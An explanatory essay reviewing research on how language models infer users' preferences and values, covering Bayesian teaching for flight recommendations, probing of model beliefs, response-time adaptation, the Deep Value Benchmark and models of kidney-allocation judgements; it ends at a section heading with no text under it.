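To make its next recommendation, the assistant averages the weights of the remaining candidates, which gives −0.75 for both features. Suppose the next set has a flight with price 0.1 and duration 0.8, another with price 0.6 and duration 0.4, and a third that is bad on both features. The averaged weights give the first two scores of −0.675 and −0.75, so the assistant recommends the first. If the user picks the second, the recommendation was wrong, but the assistant now knows that the user cares mostly about duration.

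This calculation assumes that users always pick their favourite flight. If they picked it 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the first choice would give the two middle candidates a probability of about 44% each and the outer two about 6% each. One mistaken choice could then no longer permanently rule out the correct candidate.

### What the language models learned

Most language models hardly improved over the five rounds. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. The best of the eight models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, went from 45% to 58%. These models are well behind current ones, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do.

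When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in words, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. A model may therefore score low on this task because it fails to apply the user's preferences, even if it has worked them out correctly.

People in the assistant's role did only moderately well, going from 39% to 47%. In one example from the study, the simulated user wanted an early departure and, less strongly, a short flight, and didn't care about price. In the first two sets, the flight the user chose was also the cheapest. In the third it wasn't, but 60% of the people still recommended the cheapest flight. They made the rent mistake after seeing two misleading choices, though this is a single example that the researchers selected.

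Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on ten five-round conversations with each of the 624 users. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant in the conversations always recommends the flight the user will choose, even in the first round, when it has no evidence of the user's preferences. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the models learn to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses.

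| Model | Training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, round 5 | Shopping, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Oracle | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Oracle | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
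| | Oracle | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, but imitating the Bayesian assistant, which is sometimes wrong, helped more than imitating the oracle, which is always right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that copying the Bayesian assistant's best guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and to revise. The model can't derive the oracle's first-round answer from anything it has seen, so that answer gives it no method to copy. The Bayesian assistant's mistakes are useful because they are reasonable given the evidence. To check whether wrong answers help simply by making training less rigid, the researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian assistant's error rate, and Gemma reached only 45%.

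The training conversations covered every possible user, so the flight results involve new flights but no new rules.

### From flights to hotels and shopping

The hotel task replaces the four flight features with distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task is further from the training data. It uses descriptions of real products, and each user has a few goals, such as a machine-washable shirt or a bed with a wood frame. A text-matching formula determines which product fits best. Nobody has built a Bayesian assistant for this task, because the space of possible preferences is too large to write down.

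The models trained on flights did much better than the untrained ones on both tasks. They still fell short of the Bayesian assistant, which scored 81% on hotels, and of models trained directly on shopping conversations, which scored between 81% and 84%. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was smaller for shopping, and for Qwen it wasn't statistically significant.

The results are evidence that a model can transfer a *method* for inferring preferences to a new domain. Each hotel user was new, with new weights, and the model had five rounds to learn them. The experiment doesn't test whether a rule learned about one person still holds for that person in a new domain, such as whether a traveller's taste for cheap flights predicts which hotel they would book.

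### Whether recommendations follow from beliefs

A model could recommend the right flights without having a usable estimate of the user's weights. The simplest check is to ask the model about the user's preferences. In one experiment, the simulated user asks the model to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and the researchers put the answers into the Bayesian assistant's formula. For the Bayesian-trained Gemma and Llama, this gave 72% accuracy, close to what the models achieved by recommending flights directly. Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but its stated ratings gave only 36%, barely better than guessing, so judging it by those ratings would greatly underestimate what it had learned.

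In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of the same trained models, mainly Gemma. Two of the original researchers took part, so this isn't an independent check. The team fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, that estimate the Bayesian assistant's probabilities from that activity. They call these estimates the model's decoded belief. The same probes recovered far less from the untrained model, which suggests the information came from the training, not the probes.

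They measured how often each model agreed with the Bayesian assistant, whether or not the assistant was right about the user. The Bayesian-trained model agreed 84% of the time and the oracle-trained model 69%. They then took each model's decoded beliefs and let the assistant's formula do the choosing:

- For the Bayesian-trained model, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of those beliefs.
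- For the oracle-trained model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. It had information about the user that it wasn't using.

The researchers also edited the models' beliefs by blending in activity typical of, for example, users who strongly prefer cheap flights. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have and stayed the same otherwise. A model unaffected by the edit would score about 50%. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the oracle-trained model 52%. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect. Editing the oracle-trained model with beliefs from the Bayesian-trained one raised its score to 61%, still well below 77%. So better beliefs explain part of the difference between the models, and better use of those beliefs seems to explain the rest.

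The 52% is probably the weakest of these results, because the researchers chose which layers and positions to edit by looking at the Bayesian-trained model, and the other model may store the same information elsewhere. Even in the Bayesian-trained model, an edit at a single place had no effect, and they had to change 33 positions across eight layers.

The original accuracy scores couldn't distinguish a model with poor beliefs from one that uses good beliefs poorly, and the two need different fixes. The scores also missed the Bayesian-trained model's overconfidence. On average, it gave its chosen flight a probability of 74%, while the Bayesian assistant gave its own choice 46%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the flight study, suggests that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The re-analysis supports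 the weaker claim that the model's choices follow fairly well from its beliefs, but those beliefs are only approximately right.

### Unfamiliar preferences and the time people take

The flight models' training data included every kind of user, which can't be guaranteed for any deployed system. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tests what happens when a new user's preferences are unlike those of anyone in training. Its simulated users also have a weight for each feature, but they choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The training users come from two clusters of weightings, and the unfamiliar users come from a third. The model receives some of a user's earlier comparisons alongside the new pair and has to adapt without retraining.

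| Model | Data | Familiar preferences | Unfamiliar preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | Choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| | Choices and response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| | Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

With only choices as data, both models did well on familiar kinds of preference and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on new users from the two training clusters would not have revealed this difference. Adding response times removed most or all of it, but made performance on the familiar preferences somewhat worse.

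The reason they help is that a choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. Sun and colleagues use a standard psychological model, drift diffusion, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The bigger the difference between the two scores, the faster the evidence builds up. In the model's arbitrary units of time:

| Difference in score | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
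|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.042 |

Going from a difference of 6 to one of 12 hardly changes the choices, because the person was already picking the better option almost every time. But it halves the time. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the two measurements combine into

difference in score = average choice / (2 × average time)

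This could help with the safe-or-risky case, where finding out whether winning was worth more than 10 points meant waiting for very rare slips. Under drift diffusion, winning is worth more than 10 exactly when the person picks winning over safety faster, on average, than they pick safety over losing. A rough calculation suggests that a few hundred repetitions of each question, which is still a lot but no longer an absurd number, would usually be enough to tell 11 from 9.

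Sun and colleagues go further, saying that adapting to unseen preferences from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible". Their proof covers a one-layer model that summarises a user's choices and then applies one fixed linear conversion to get the weights, but the correct conversion is curved. Suppose the two options in each comparison differ by one unit in a single feature, and the model has learned its conversion from users whose weights are all about 1. For a user with weights of 3 on price and 1 on duration, it will estimate about 2 and 1. It will then wrongly predict that the user would give up one unit of price for two and a half units of duration.

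The limitation comes from that model, not the data. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that enough noisy choices determine the weights if people follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer could also fit a new model to the new user. GPT-2's drop to 69.4% suggests that larger networks can have the same trouble in practice, but that result comes from one network trained on two clusters of users.

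Some of the improvement may also come from averaging. The method averages choices and times over several simulated people with the same weights, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, averaged choices already show how strong a preference is. If the choices-only models received single answers, the comparison overstates how much response times help.

The same paper includes a small test on real people, using data from an earlier experiment in which 42 participants chose between pairs of foods and received one food from the chosen pair at random. Given 16 earlier choices, GPT-2 correctly predicted 67.5% of choices for participants seen in training and 63.1% for held-out participants. Adding response times raised these figures to 71.0% and 70.5%. Without response times, the gap between the two groups is much smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because the held-out participants weren't very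 different from the others. The model was also given each participant's own ratings of the foods, which provided much of the information needed to predict their choices.

Response times are harder to use outside a laboratory. A long description takes longer to read, and a phone call during a choice causes a delay that looks like indecision. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be difficult to collect.

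### When the travellers are real

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each person rated their preferences for the four features and was then told to stick to those ratings when choosing from five sets of flights. Only 60% of their choices matched the flight that their ratings implied.

The untrained models scored much better on simulated users whose weights matched preferences that real people had reported. Gemma scored around 60% on these users, up from 37% on the full range. Most people like cheap flights, so a model can do well by assuming that everyone does. Gemma was still learning nothing about the individual. When the researchers tested it on new flights, using each person's ratings as the correct answers, its accuracy fell as it saw more of that person's choices. A realistic population hides this failure, which is obvious when simulated users' preferences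 are evenly spread.

With real people, the Bayesian-trained language models also beat the Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle noise better than symbolic programs do. But their Bayesian assistant assumes that people never make mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently eliminate the right rule. A version that allowed for mistakes, as in the earlier 80% example, would be a fairer comparison.

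They attribute the 60% to people not following their own preferences. That may be right, but a weighted sum of four ratings could also be a bad description of how people choose flights. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to show people the same set twice. If people choose differently the second time, they are inconsistent, and if they make the same "wrong" choice again, the formula is probably wrong.

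Simulated users can't show whether real preferences follow the formula, because they are built to follow it. Qiu and colleagues call them highly simplified and note that real preferences may change over time. Real travellers may also care about things that aren't on the list, such as the airline, or have rules that aren't weightings at all. For example, someone might refuse to leave before 7 a.m. and otherwise buy the cheapest ticket. Moving a flight from 6 a.m. to 8 a.m. matters more to this person than any saving, but moving it from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. doesn't matter at all. No single weight on departure time can represent both preferences. All 624 candidates would therefore be wrong about this traveller, and more rounds of updating wouldn't correct the error.

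## Tests that separate a person's values from surface features

The flight studies gave every feature a number and varied the features independently, so a few choices could show which ones mattered. Values are harder to isolate. Software has no published fairness score, for example, so a model has to recognise fairness in a description that also contains many other details. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, to test whether language models rely on the value or on the other details.

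The model reads an imaginary user's past choices, in which a value and a surface feature always go together. It then predicts which of two options the user would choose, one with only the value and one with only the surface feature. The score is the share of these questions on which the model picks the option with the user's supposed value.

### One question from the benchmark

In one example, the user is choosing AI software for legal work. The supposed value is non-maleficence (not harming others), and it always comes with frequent feedback. The rival value is reparation (correcting past errors), which always comes with minimal feedback. In shortened form:

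| | Non-maleficence option | Reparation option | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four past choices | Avoids pitfalls that could harm anyone, and gives regular updates | Reviews past decisions for inaccuracies, and gives updates only as needed | Non-maleficence |
| Test question | Keeps communications from harming the team or its cases, and interrupts only when necessary | Finds and resolves communication errors, and gives frequent, detailed updates | The model has to predict it |

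The table makes the swap look cleaner than it is. One of the past choices describes regular updates as something that "may help anticipate and prevent any potential issues", which makes the surface feature a means to the value. The reparation option in the test question deals with "potential" errors, which sounds more like preventing harm than making up for it. A user who cared only about avoiding harm could reasonably pick either option. How often a legal assistant reports back is also a real property of the product, which a lawyer could have good reasons to care about. This is a single item, and others may be cleaner.

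### How the researchers built it

The benchmark uses eleven values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, including justice and fidelity. The other five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including tradition and universalism, which here means considering everyone's welfare. For the surface features, Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. They removed duplicates, and crowdworkers rated the remaining 38 pairs. The researchers kept 20 that the raters considered more shallow than deep, favouring pairs that applied widely and had no obviously better side.

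They then sampled 400 combinations of two values, two features and one of eight settings, such as healthcare or finance. For each combination, a language model wrote 40 past choices and 40 test questions. It was told not to name the values, but it was not told to avoid naming the surface features. This may have made the features easier to follow, because a phrase like "only when necessary" can recur almost word for word, while the model being tested has to recognise a value from descriptions that change. Rent was easier to follow than commute time in the flat hunt for the same reason.

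Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 past choices (the smallest number is four in the results) and answered ten test questions for each combination, one at a time, for a total of 400 × 3 × 10 = 12,000 prompts per model. The nine models gave 104,725 usable answers, about 97% of the possible total.

### Thirty per cent

The models followed the value in 30% of cases. The table shows how often each model did so with the ordinary prompt and with two variations, which the researchers tried on a sample of 1,302 questions.

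| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
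| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Reasoning lowered every model's score. The researchers asked for a rationale of only 50 words, and these rationales often mentioned the surface features, which may have drawn the models' attention to them. Larger models did slightly worse overall, but they scored below a smaller model from the same family in only three of five comparisons. The number of past choices made almost no difference, with scores of 31%, 30% and 30% from the shortest list to the longest.

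The large number of answers makes these figures look more precise than they are, because the answers all come from the same 400 combinations and eleven values. For GPT-4.1 mini, treating every answer as independent gives a range of 23% to 24%, while allowing for differences between values gives 18% to 29%. All nine models stay below 50% with both calculations.

How often models followed a value depended more on the value than on the setting. They followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, and followed fidelity and self-improvement least often. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each value's popularity and distinctiveness from 1 to 10. Each extra point for popularity was associated with 14% lower odds of following the value, and each extra point for distinctiveness with 25% higher odds.

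### When both rules fit every example

These scores are hard to interpret because the value and the surface feature predict every past choice equally well. Under Bayes' rule:

odds after the examples = odds before × (chance of these choices under the value rule / chance of these choices under the surface rule)

The value rule and the surface rule give the past choices the same probability, whether there are five examples or forty. An observer who starts out giving the value rule a 30% chance and the surface rule 70% will therefore still do so after reading all of them. The score measures which rule a model assumes by default. It doesn't show that the model missed evidence for the value rule, because the past choices don't favor either rule.

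This also changes what the flat scores mean. Ashkinaze and colleagues take them as a sign that extra examples didn't help, but extra examples of this kind wouldn't help even an ideal reasoner. They could have helped a model that was slow to notice the value in the descriptions, so the flat scores suggest that if the models had this problem, more examples didn't fix it.

An observer with no default would score about 50%, so a score of 30% indicates a lean towards surface features. The score doesn't measure how sure a model is, because a model that was 70% sure of the surface rule on every question, and always gave its best guess, would score 0%. The lean also varies between questions. If two models each followed the value on a random 30% of questions, they would agree 58% of the time, but pairs of models in the study agreed 74% of the time.

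The study doesn't show that the lean is a mistake. In the flight studies, the researchers set the user's weights, so there was a right answer. This study treats the value as the user's reason, but a user who cared only about frequent updates would have made the same choices, and a user who cared equally about both would have no clear preference between the swapped options. To call a model's default wrong, we would need to know how often real people with such a record go by the value, which the study doesn't measure.

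Ashkinaze and colleagues use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires to explain what makes values deep. On this view, values are things people want to want, while shallow preferences are things they merely want. This is a decent reason for an assistant to *serve* someone's values when the two conflict, but the models had to predict what the user would *choose*, and people often choose what they merely want. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values don't always guide choices and that predicting the value-aligned option isn't always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

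### When the model knows which rule to use

The default can't easily explain why the models did so badly even when the researchers told them to follow the user's underlying values over shallow preferences whenever the two conflicted. That instruction specified which kind of rule to use, yet it raised the average score by only three points.

One possible explanation is that the values are hard to see in the descriptions. The researchers checked this with two studies of people:

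- They told 20 crowdworkers which of two values a user preferred and asked which option the user would pick. The crowdworkers chose the expected option in 91% of 200 trials. Language models managed 95% on the same task.
- They told 21 others which value and surface feature each option was meant to express, and asked them to match the descriptions to the options. The crowdworkers were right in 98% of 210 trials, and language models in 99%.

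The first study is good evidence that the values are visible, because the crowdworkers knew nothing about the user's surface preferences. The second is weaker evidence than its 98% suggests, since anyone told to look for frequent feedback could find the right option without thinking about values. Both studies used the original pairings of values and features, so neither tests whether the values are as easy to see in the swapped options.

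The models could therefore act on a value when they were given its name, unlike the untrained Gemma in the flight study, which did badly even with a description of the user's preferences. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to infer the value from past choices. A forum post, *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, similarly argues from these results that the models can represent values but don't learn to express them in this set-up. If that is right, users would avoid the problem by stating their values in words, provided the statements are accurate.

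This explanation is plausible, but it is not the only one. When the models had the value's name, they had no list of past choices, so no surface pattern favored a different answer. A fairer comparison would give them both the name and the past choices, then ask about swapped options.

The instruction also assumes that the models divide features into deep and shallow the way the researchers do. A model might reasonably treat regular updates as transparency, which sounds like a value. People didn't find the division obvious either. In a third study, 28 crowdworkers rated pairs on a scale from −2 (a deep value) to +2 (a shallow preference). The values averaged −0.98, but the candidate surface features averaged only 0.34. When only the final 20 features were included, raters who took a side sorted values and features correctly 91% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers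 had used the same ratings to choose the 20.

Having the models read the past choices and then name the user's value would help separate these explanations. A model that named non-maleficence but still picked the option with frequent updates would have a different problem from one that named transparency.

### How people read a bundled choice

None of the three human studies gave people the models' task, which was to read a list of past choices and then predict a swapped one, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%.

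The closest comparison comes from experiments on how people work out what someone else likes. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing some bags of candy and which bag a person had chosen. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy, X, which was always in the chosen bag. Six of the cards show how they treated bundles:

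| Chosen bag | Rejected bag | Position in the average ranking (47 = strongest evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C and D | 47 |
| X | A | 34 |
| X and A | A and B | 30 |
| X and A | B and C | 26 |
| X and A | B | 16 |
| X and A | X and B | 11 |

The cards in positions 30 and 26 give the cleanest comparison because every bag holds two candies. When both bags contain A, only X can explain the choice. When the rejected bag contains neither A nor X, the person may have wanted either one, and the students treated the choice as slightly weaker evidence for X. So the students seem to have noticed the confound, though the two cards are only four places apart.

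Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with those from a model that uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much a person likes each candy from their choices. The model is built on two assumptions: a bag's value is the sum of its candies' values, and people usually choose the bag they value most, following a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for any number of options. Its predictions differed from the students' average ranking by only 2.3 places on average. The researchers also tried adding up simple cues, such as the number of rejected bags. After they excluded two outliers, 41 students remained, and for 14 of them even ten cues couldn't match the Bayesian model's accuracy.

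In the Bayesian model, choosing a bag with X and A over a bag with B and C raises the estimates for X and A equally. If the next choice were between a bag with X and B and a bag with A and C, the model would not favour either. A person who reasoned this way about the Deep Value Benchmark, with no other assumptions about what users want, would score about 50%.

But people usually do have assumptions about what others like. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If it is also the only box with a cookie, an observer may well decide that she wanted the cookie. Her choice doesn't favour that explanation, but the observer knows that cookies are popular. A language model that attributes a user's choices to a preference for frequent updates could be relying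 on similar background assumptions, correct or not. Alice is only an illustration, though, and the experiments deliberately gave participants no reason to expect one candy to be more popular than another.

The same reasoning may explain why models were more likely to follow values they rated as unpopular. A choice that nearly everyone would make reveals little about the person making it, so a user who keeps choosing in line with an unusual value stands out more.

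People also disagree about bundles. In a second experiment, the 2011 study replaced the candies with electric shocks, and 42 other students ranked choices by how tolerable the person seemed to find shock X. Suppose someone accepts four shocks, including X, to avoid a single different one. This could mean that X is quite tolerable, or it could leave open which of the four the person minds least. Two versions of the Bayesian model capture these two readings. The first fitted a group of eight students best and the second a group of twelve, while another nine used rules that neither version captured well. (The researchers excluded three students as outliers and couldn't group the other ten.)

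If people vary this much in their judgments about shocks, a human score on the Deep Value Benchmark might also combine several ways of reasoning. The comparison is only partial, because candies and shocks aren't values, and the students ranked evidence by strength rather than predicting a new choice. They could express doubt through their rankings, but the language models had to answer "Option A" or "Option B", so even a slight lean toward one option counted as a full answer.

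### Breaking the tie

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is of the newer kind trained to reason at length. Nobody seems to have published results on this test for 2026 models or for models fine-tuned for it, so the 30% figure may be out of date.

The closest fine-tuning work is Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate copies of four language models on single values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its own models, then tested each copy on dilemmas involving other values. Training consistently moved the copies towards the intended value. Its effects on other values had almost no correlation with how similar the values' descriptions were (0.05), but a stronger one with similarity in the models' internal activity (0.45). This suggests that a value's name is a poor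 guide to what a model learns from examples of it. But Liu and colleagues changed the models' own behaviour rather than asking them to infer a user's values, and they didn't deliberately pair each value with a surface feature. Their results therefore leave open whether fine-tuning would raise scores on the Deep Value Benchmark.

The test would be more informative with a partial confound, where the value and the feature favor different options in a few past choices. Such a version may already exist, but none is well known. It would also be more realistic. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their perfect confound a worst case and note that natural confounds are partial and variable, as shortcut features in ordinary feedback data tend to be.

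If users break their own rule one time in ten, a single choice of the value over the surface feature multiplies the odds of the value rule by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For the observer who starts out giving that rule a 30% chance, this raises its probability to 79%, and a second such choice raises it to 97%. If a language model's score rose in a similar way, its default would be fairly harmless, because a little evidence would correct it. If the score stayed near 30%, the model would be ignoring evidence it had. Half of the users should follow the surface feature instead, because otherwise a model could pass by always choosing the value, whatever the user had done.

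## Predicting moral judgements and recovering how people reach them

In the Deep Value Benchmark, the value and the surface feature always appear together in the examples, so the examples can't show which one a user follows. Researchers studying kidney allocation avoid this problem by asking real people hundreds of questions in which most features vary at random. Their best models predict about nine in ten choices. It is much less clear whether these models also recover how people decide.

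### Two patients and one kidney

The main data come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). In each question, members of the public read about two fictional patients who needed a transplant and chose which of them should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

In Study One, the questions gave four facts about each patient: the decades of life they would gain, their number of child dependents, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The values in most pairs were random, so patients with children were no more likely than others to be heavy drinkers. This removes the kind of correlation that made it easy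 to mistake rent for commute time.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) used these data to fit a separate model to each person, because people disagree so much about who should come first. They modelled 15 people from Study One, averaging 383 usable answers each, and 40 from Study Two, averaging 330. They trained each model on a random 70% of one person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times.

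### Processing each feature before adding

The standard choice for this task is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. It assumes that a second child counts for exactly as much as the first. Cousins and colleagues wanted a model that is "cognitively faithful", meaning that it represents the steps people actually take. Their model has two stages. It first applies a learned rule to each feature, which they call editing, and then combines the results. In its probabilistic version, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and patient A's score is

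s(A) = h₁(A₁) + h₂(A₂) + …

Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature and h₁ is the rule for that feature. For someone with 0, 1 or 2 dependents, the rule could take several forms:

| Rule for dependents | Points for 0 | Points for 1 | Points for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Threshold (any or none) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Diminishing weight | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

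Logistic regression gives each feature a constant weight, which can be zero. For the real participants, the new model's rules can also depend on one other feature. For example, life gained might matter only for patients without dependents.

The model requires each rule to move in one direction, so more of a feature can't be good up to a point and bad after it. This restriction is reasonable for crimes, but less so for obesity, which in Study Two ranged from underweight to very morbidly obese. A participant could easily have thought both extremes were worse than normal weight.

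Cousins and colleagues derive the additive form from a few assumptions about choices. They assume that the order of presentation doesn't matter, and that the chance of preferring A to C follows from the chances of preferring A to B and B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time will prefer A to C 88% of the time. A further assumption limits how features can interact. These assumptions are weaker than the usual ones in choice theory, but they concern only the probabilities of choices. A person whose choices satisfy them behaves *as if* they scored each feature and added the scores, but may decide in a quite different way.

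### Nearly equal accuracies

The table shows average accuracy on the held-out answers, including those of five simulated deciders.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural network | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Drift diffusion (also uses response times) | 0.89 | 0.88 | – |
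| Neural network classifier | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Logistic regression also follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but computes its scores as weighted sums. The gap between 0.89 and 0.78 in Study Two is therefore evidence about the neural network that produced the scores, not about the formula.

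On real people, the new model is at most one point better than logistic regression, while accuracies typically varied by about five or six points from one participant to the next. If these were the only results, there would be little reason to prefer the more complicated model. (Participants sometimes changed their answers between sessions, so no model could have predicted every choice.)

The new model has a clearer advantage on the simulated deciders, which are programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. But on these deciders, an existing method, the additive model with smooth curves, comes within a point of it. The additive model also processes each feature separately before adding the results. It does worse on the real participants, perhaps because its curves are flexible enough to fit noise in a few hundred answers.

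### A decider whose rule is known

The simulated decider called DM1 shows what a model can recover when somebody knows the answer. DM1 compares two patients as follows:

1. The patient who would gain more years of life gets 1 point.
2. Each patient with any dependents gets 1 point.
3. Each patient who has waited more than six years gets 1 point.
4. DM1 subtracts one total from the other, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the patient the result favours.

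DM1 ignores past crimes. The new model predicted 76% of DM1's held-out choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree. The new model's learned rules correctly showed a jump between no dependents and one, and another at about six years of waiting. Logistic regression couldn't show these thresholds because it can only fit straight lines, and the decision tree didn't show them clearly.

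These accuracies look low because DM1's choices are noisy. When the two patients' points differ by 1, DM1 picks the patient with more points only 84% of the time, and when the points are equal, it chooses at random. If half of all patients had dependents and half had waited more than six years, someone who knew the rule exactly would predict about 80% of the choices correctly, so 76% is quite close to the best possible score. The two-percentage-point lead over logistic regression amounts to six of the 300 test choices.

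The new model still can't represent DM1 exactly. Suppose three patients would gain 30, 20 and 10 years of life and are otherwise identical. DM1 gives 1 point to whoever would gain more, however large the difference, so it picks that patient with 84% probability in all three comparisons. The new model has to give each patient a score. Under its formula, if it picks 30 years over 20 with 84% probability, and 20 over 10 with the same probability, it must pick 30 over 10 with about 97% probability. DM1 therefore violates the assumption about A, B and C from which Cousins and colleagues derive their model.

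Another simulated decider, DM5, applies this kind of comparison to every feature. It counts how many features favour each patient and picks the patient with the higher count. DM5's preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. DM5 was also the only one of the five simulated deciders on which the new model failed to beat both logistic regression and a neural network. The paper doesn't connect these two facts, but the first is a likely explanation for the second.

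### What two points can hide

Cousins and colleagues also describe a real participant, P4 from Study One. The new model was right about 78% of P4's held-out choices, logistic regression 76% and the decision tree 70%. In the new model's account of P4:

- dependents and drinking matter most;
- past crimes hardly matter;
- life gained matters only if the patient has no dependents;
- having one dependent instead of none matters much more than having two instead of one;
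- life gained and drinking have thresholds of their own in some cases.

Logistic regression recovered only the first two points. The decision tree recovered the first, third and fourth, despite being six points less accurate. But nobody knows P4's actual rule, and Cousins and colleagues took the list from the new model, so that model was bound to match it. The evidence that the model can recover a rule comes from DM1 and the other simulated deciders.

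A model can miss a threshold and lose almost no accuracy. For example, suppose someone gives a patient 3 points for having any dependents, subtracts 1 point for each daily drink, and then chooses between patients using the Bradley–Terry formula. As in Study One, patients have 0, 1 or 2 dependents and 0, 2 or 4 drinks, all equally likely. A weighted sum with 1.5 points per dependent and −1 per drink is close to the best linear fit.

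| Patient A | Patient B | A's lead under the person's rule | A's lead under the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 2 drinks | 0 dependents, 0 drinks | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2 dependents, 2 drinks | 0 dependents, 0 drinks | +1 | +1 |
| 2 dependents, 0 drinks | 1 dependent, 0 drinks | 0 | +1.5 |
| 5 dependents, 4 drinks | 1 dependent, 0 drinks | −4 | +2 |

Within the study's range, the two rules favour opposite patients only in pairs like the one in the first row, which make up about 5% of all pairs. The person isn't very sure about these pairs and follows their own rule in only 73% of them. The true rule would therefore predict 82.8% of all choices and the weighted sum 80.5%. In the third row, the weighted sum predicts a preference that the person doesn't have, but this doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the person chooses at random and any prediction is right half the time.

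If a test contained only pairs like the first row, the true rule would score 73% and the weighted sum 27%. In the fourth row, which lies outside the study's range, the person would pick patient B 98% of the time, but the weighted sum favours A.

With two options, exactly one of two models is right whenever they disagree, so

gap in accuracy = share of pairs on which they disagree × (2a − 1)

where a is the better model's accuracy on those pairs. A two-point gap could mean that the models disagree on 2% of pairs and the better one is always right. It could also mean that they disagree on 20% and the better one is right 55% of the time. Cousins and colleagues could report accuracy on just the disputed pairs without collecting new data. But if P4 gave an average number of answers, each test set contains about 115 choices, so the two-point lead is only about two choices and may well be luck.

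### What people say about their reasons

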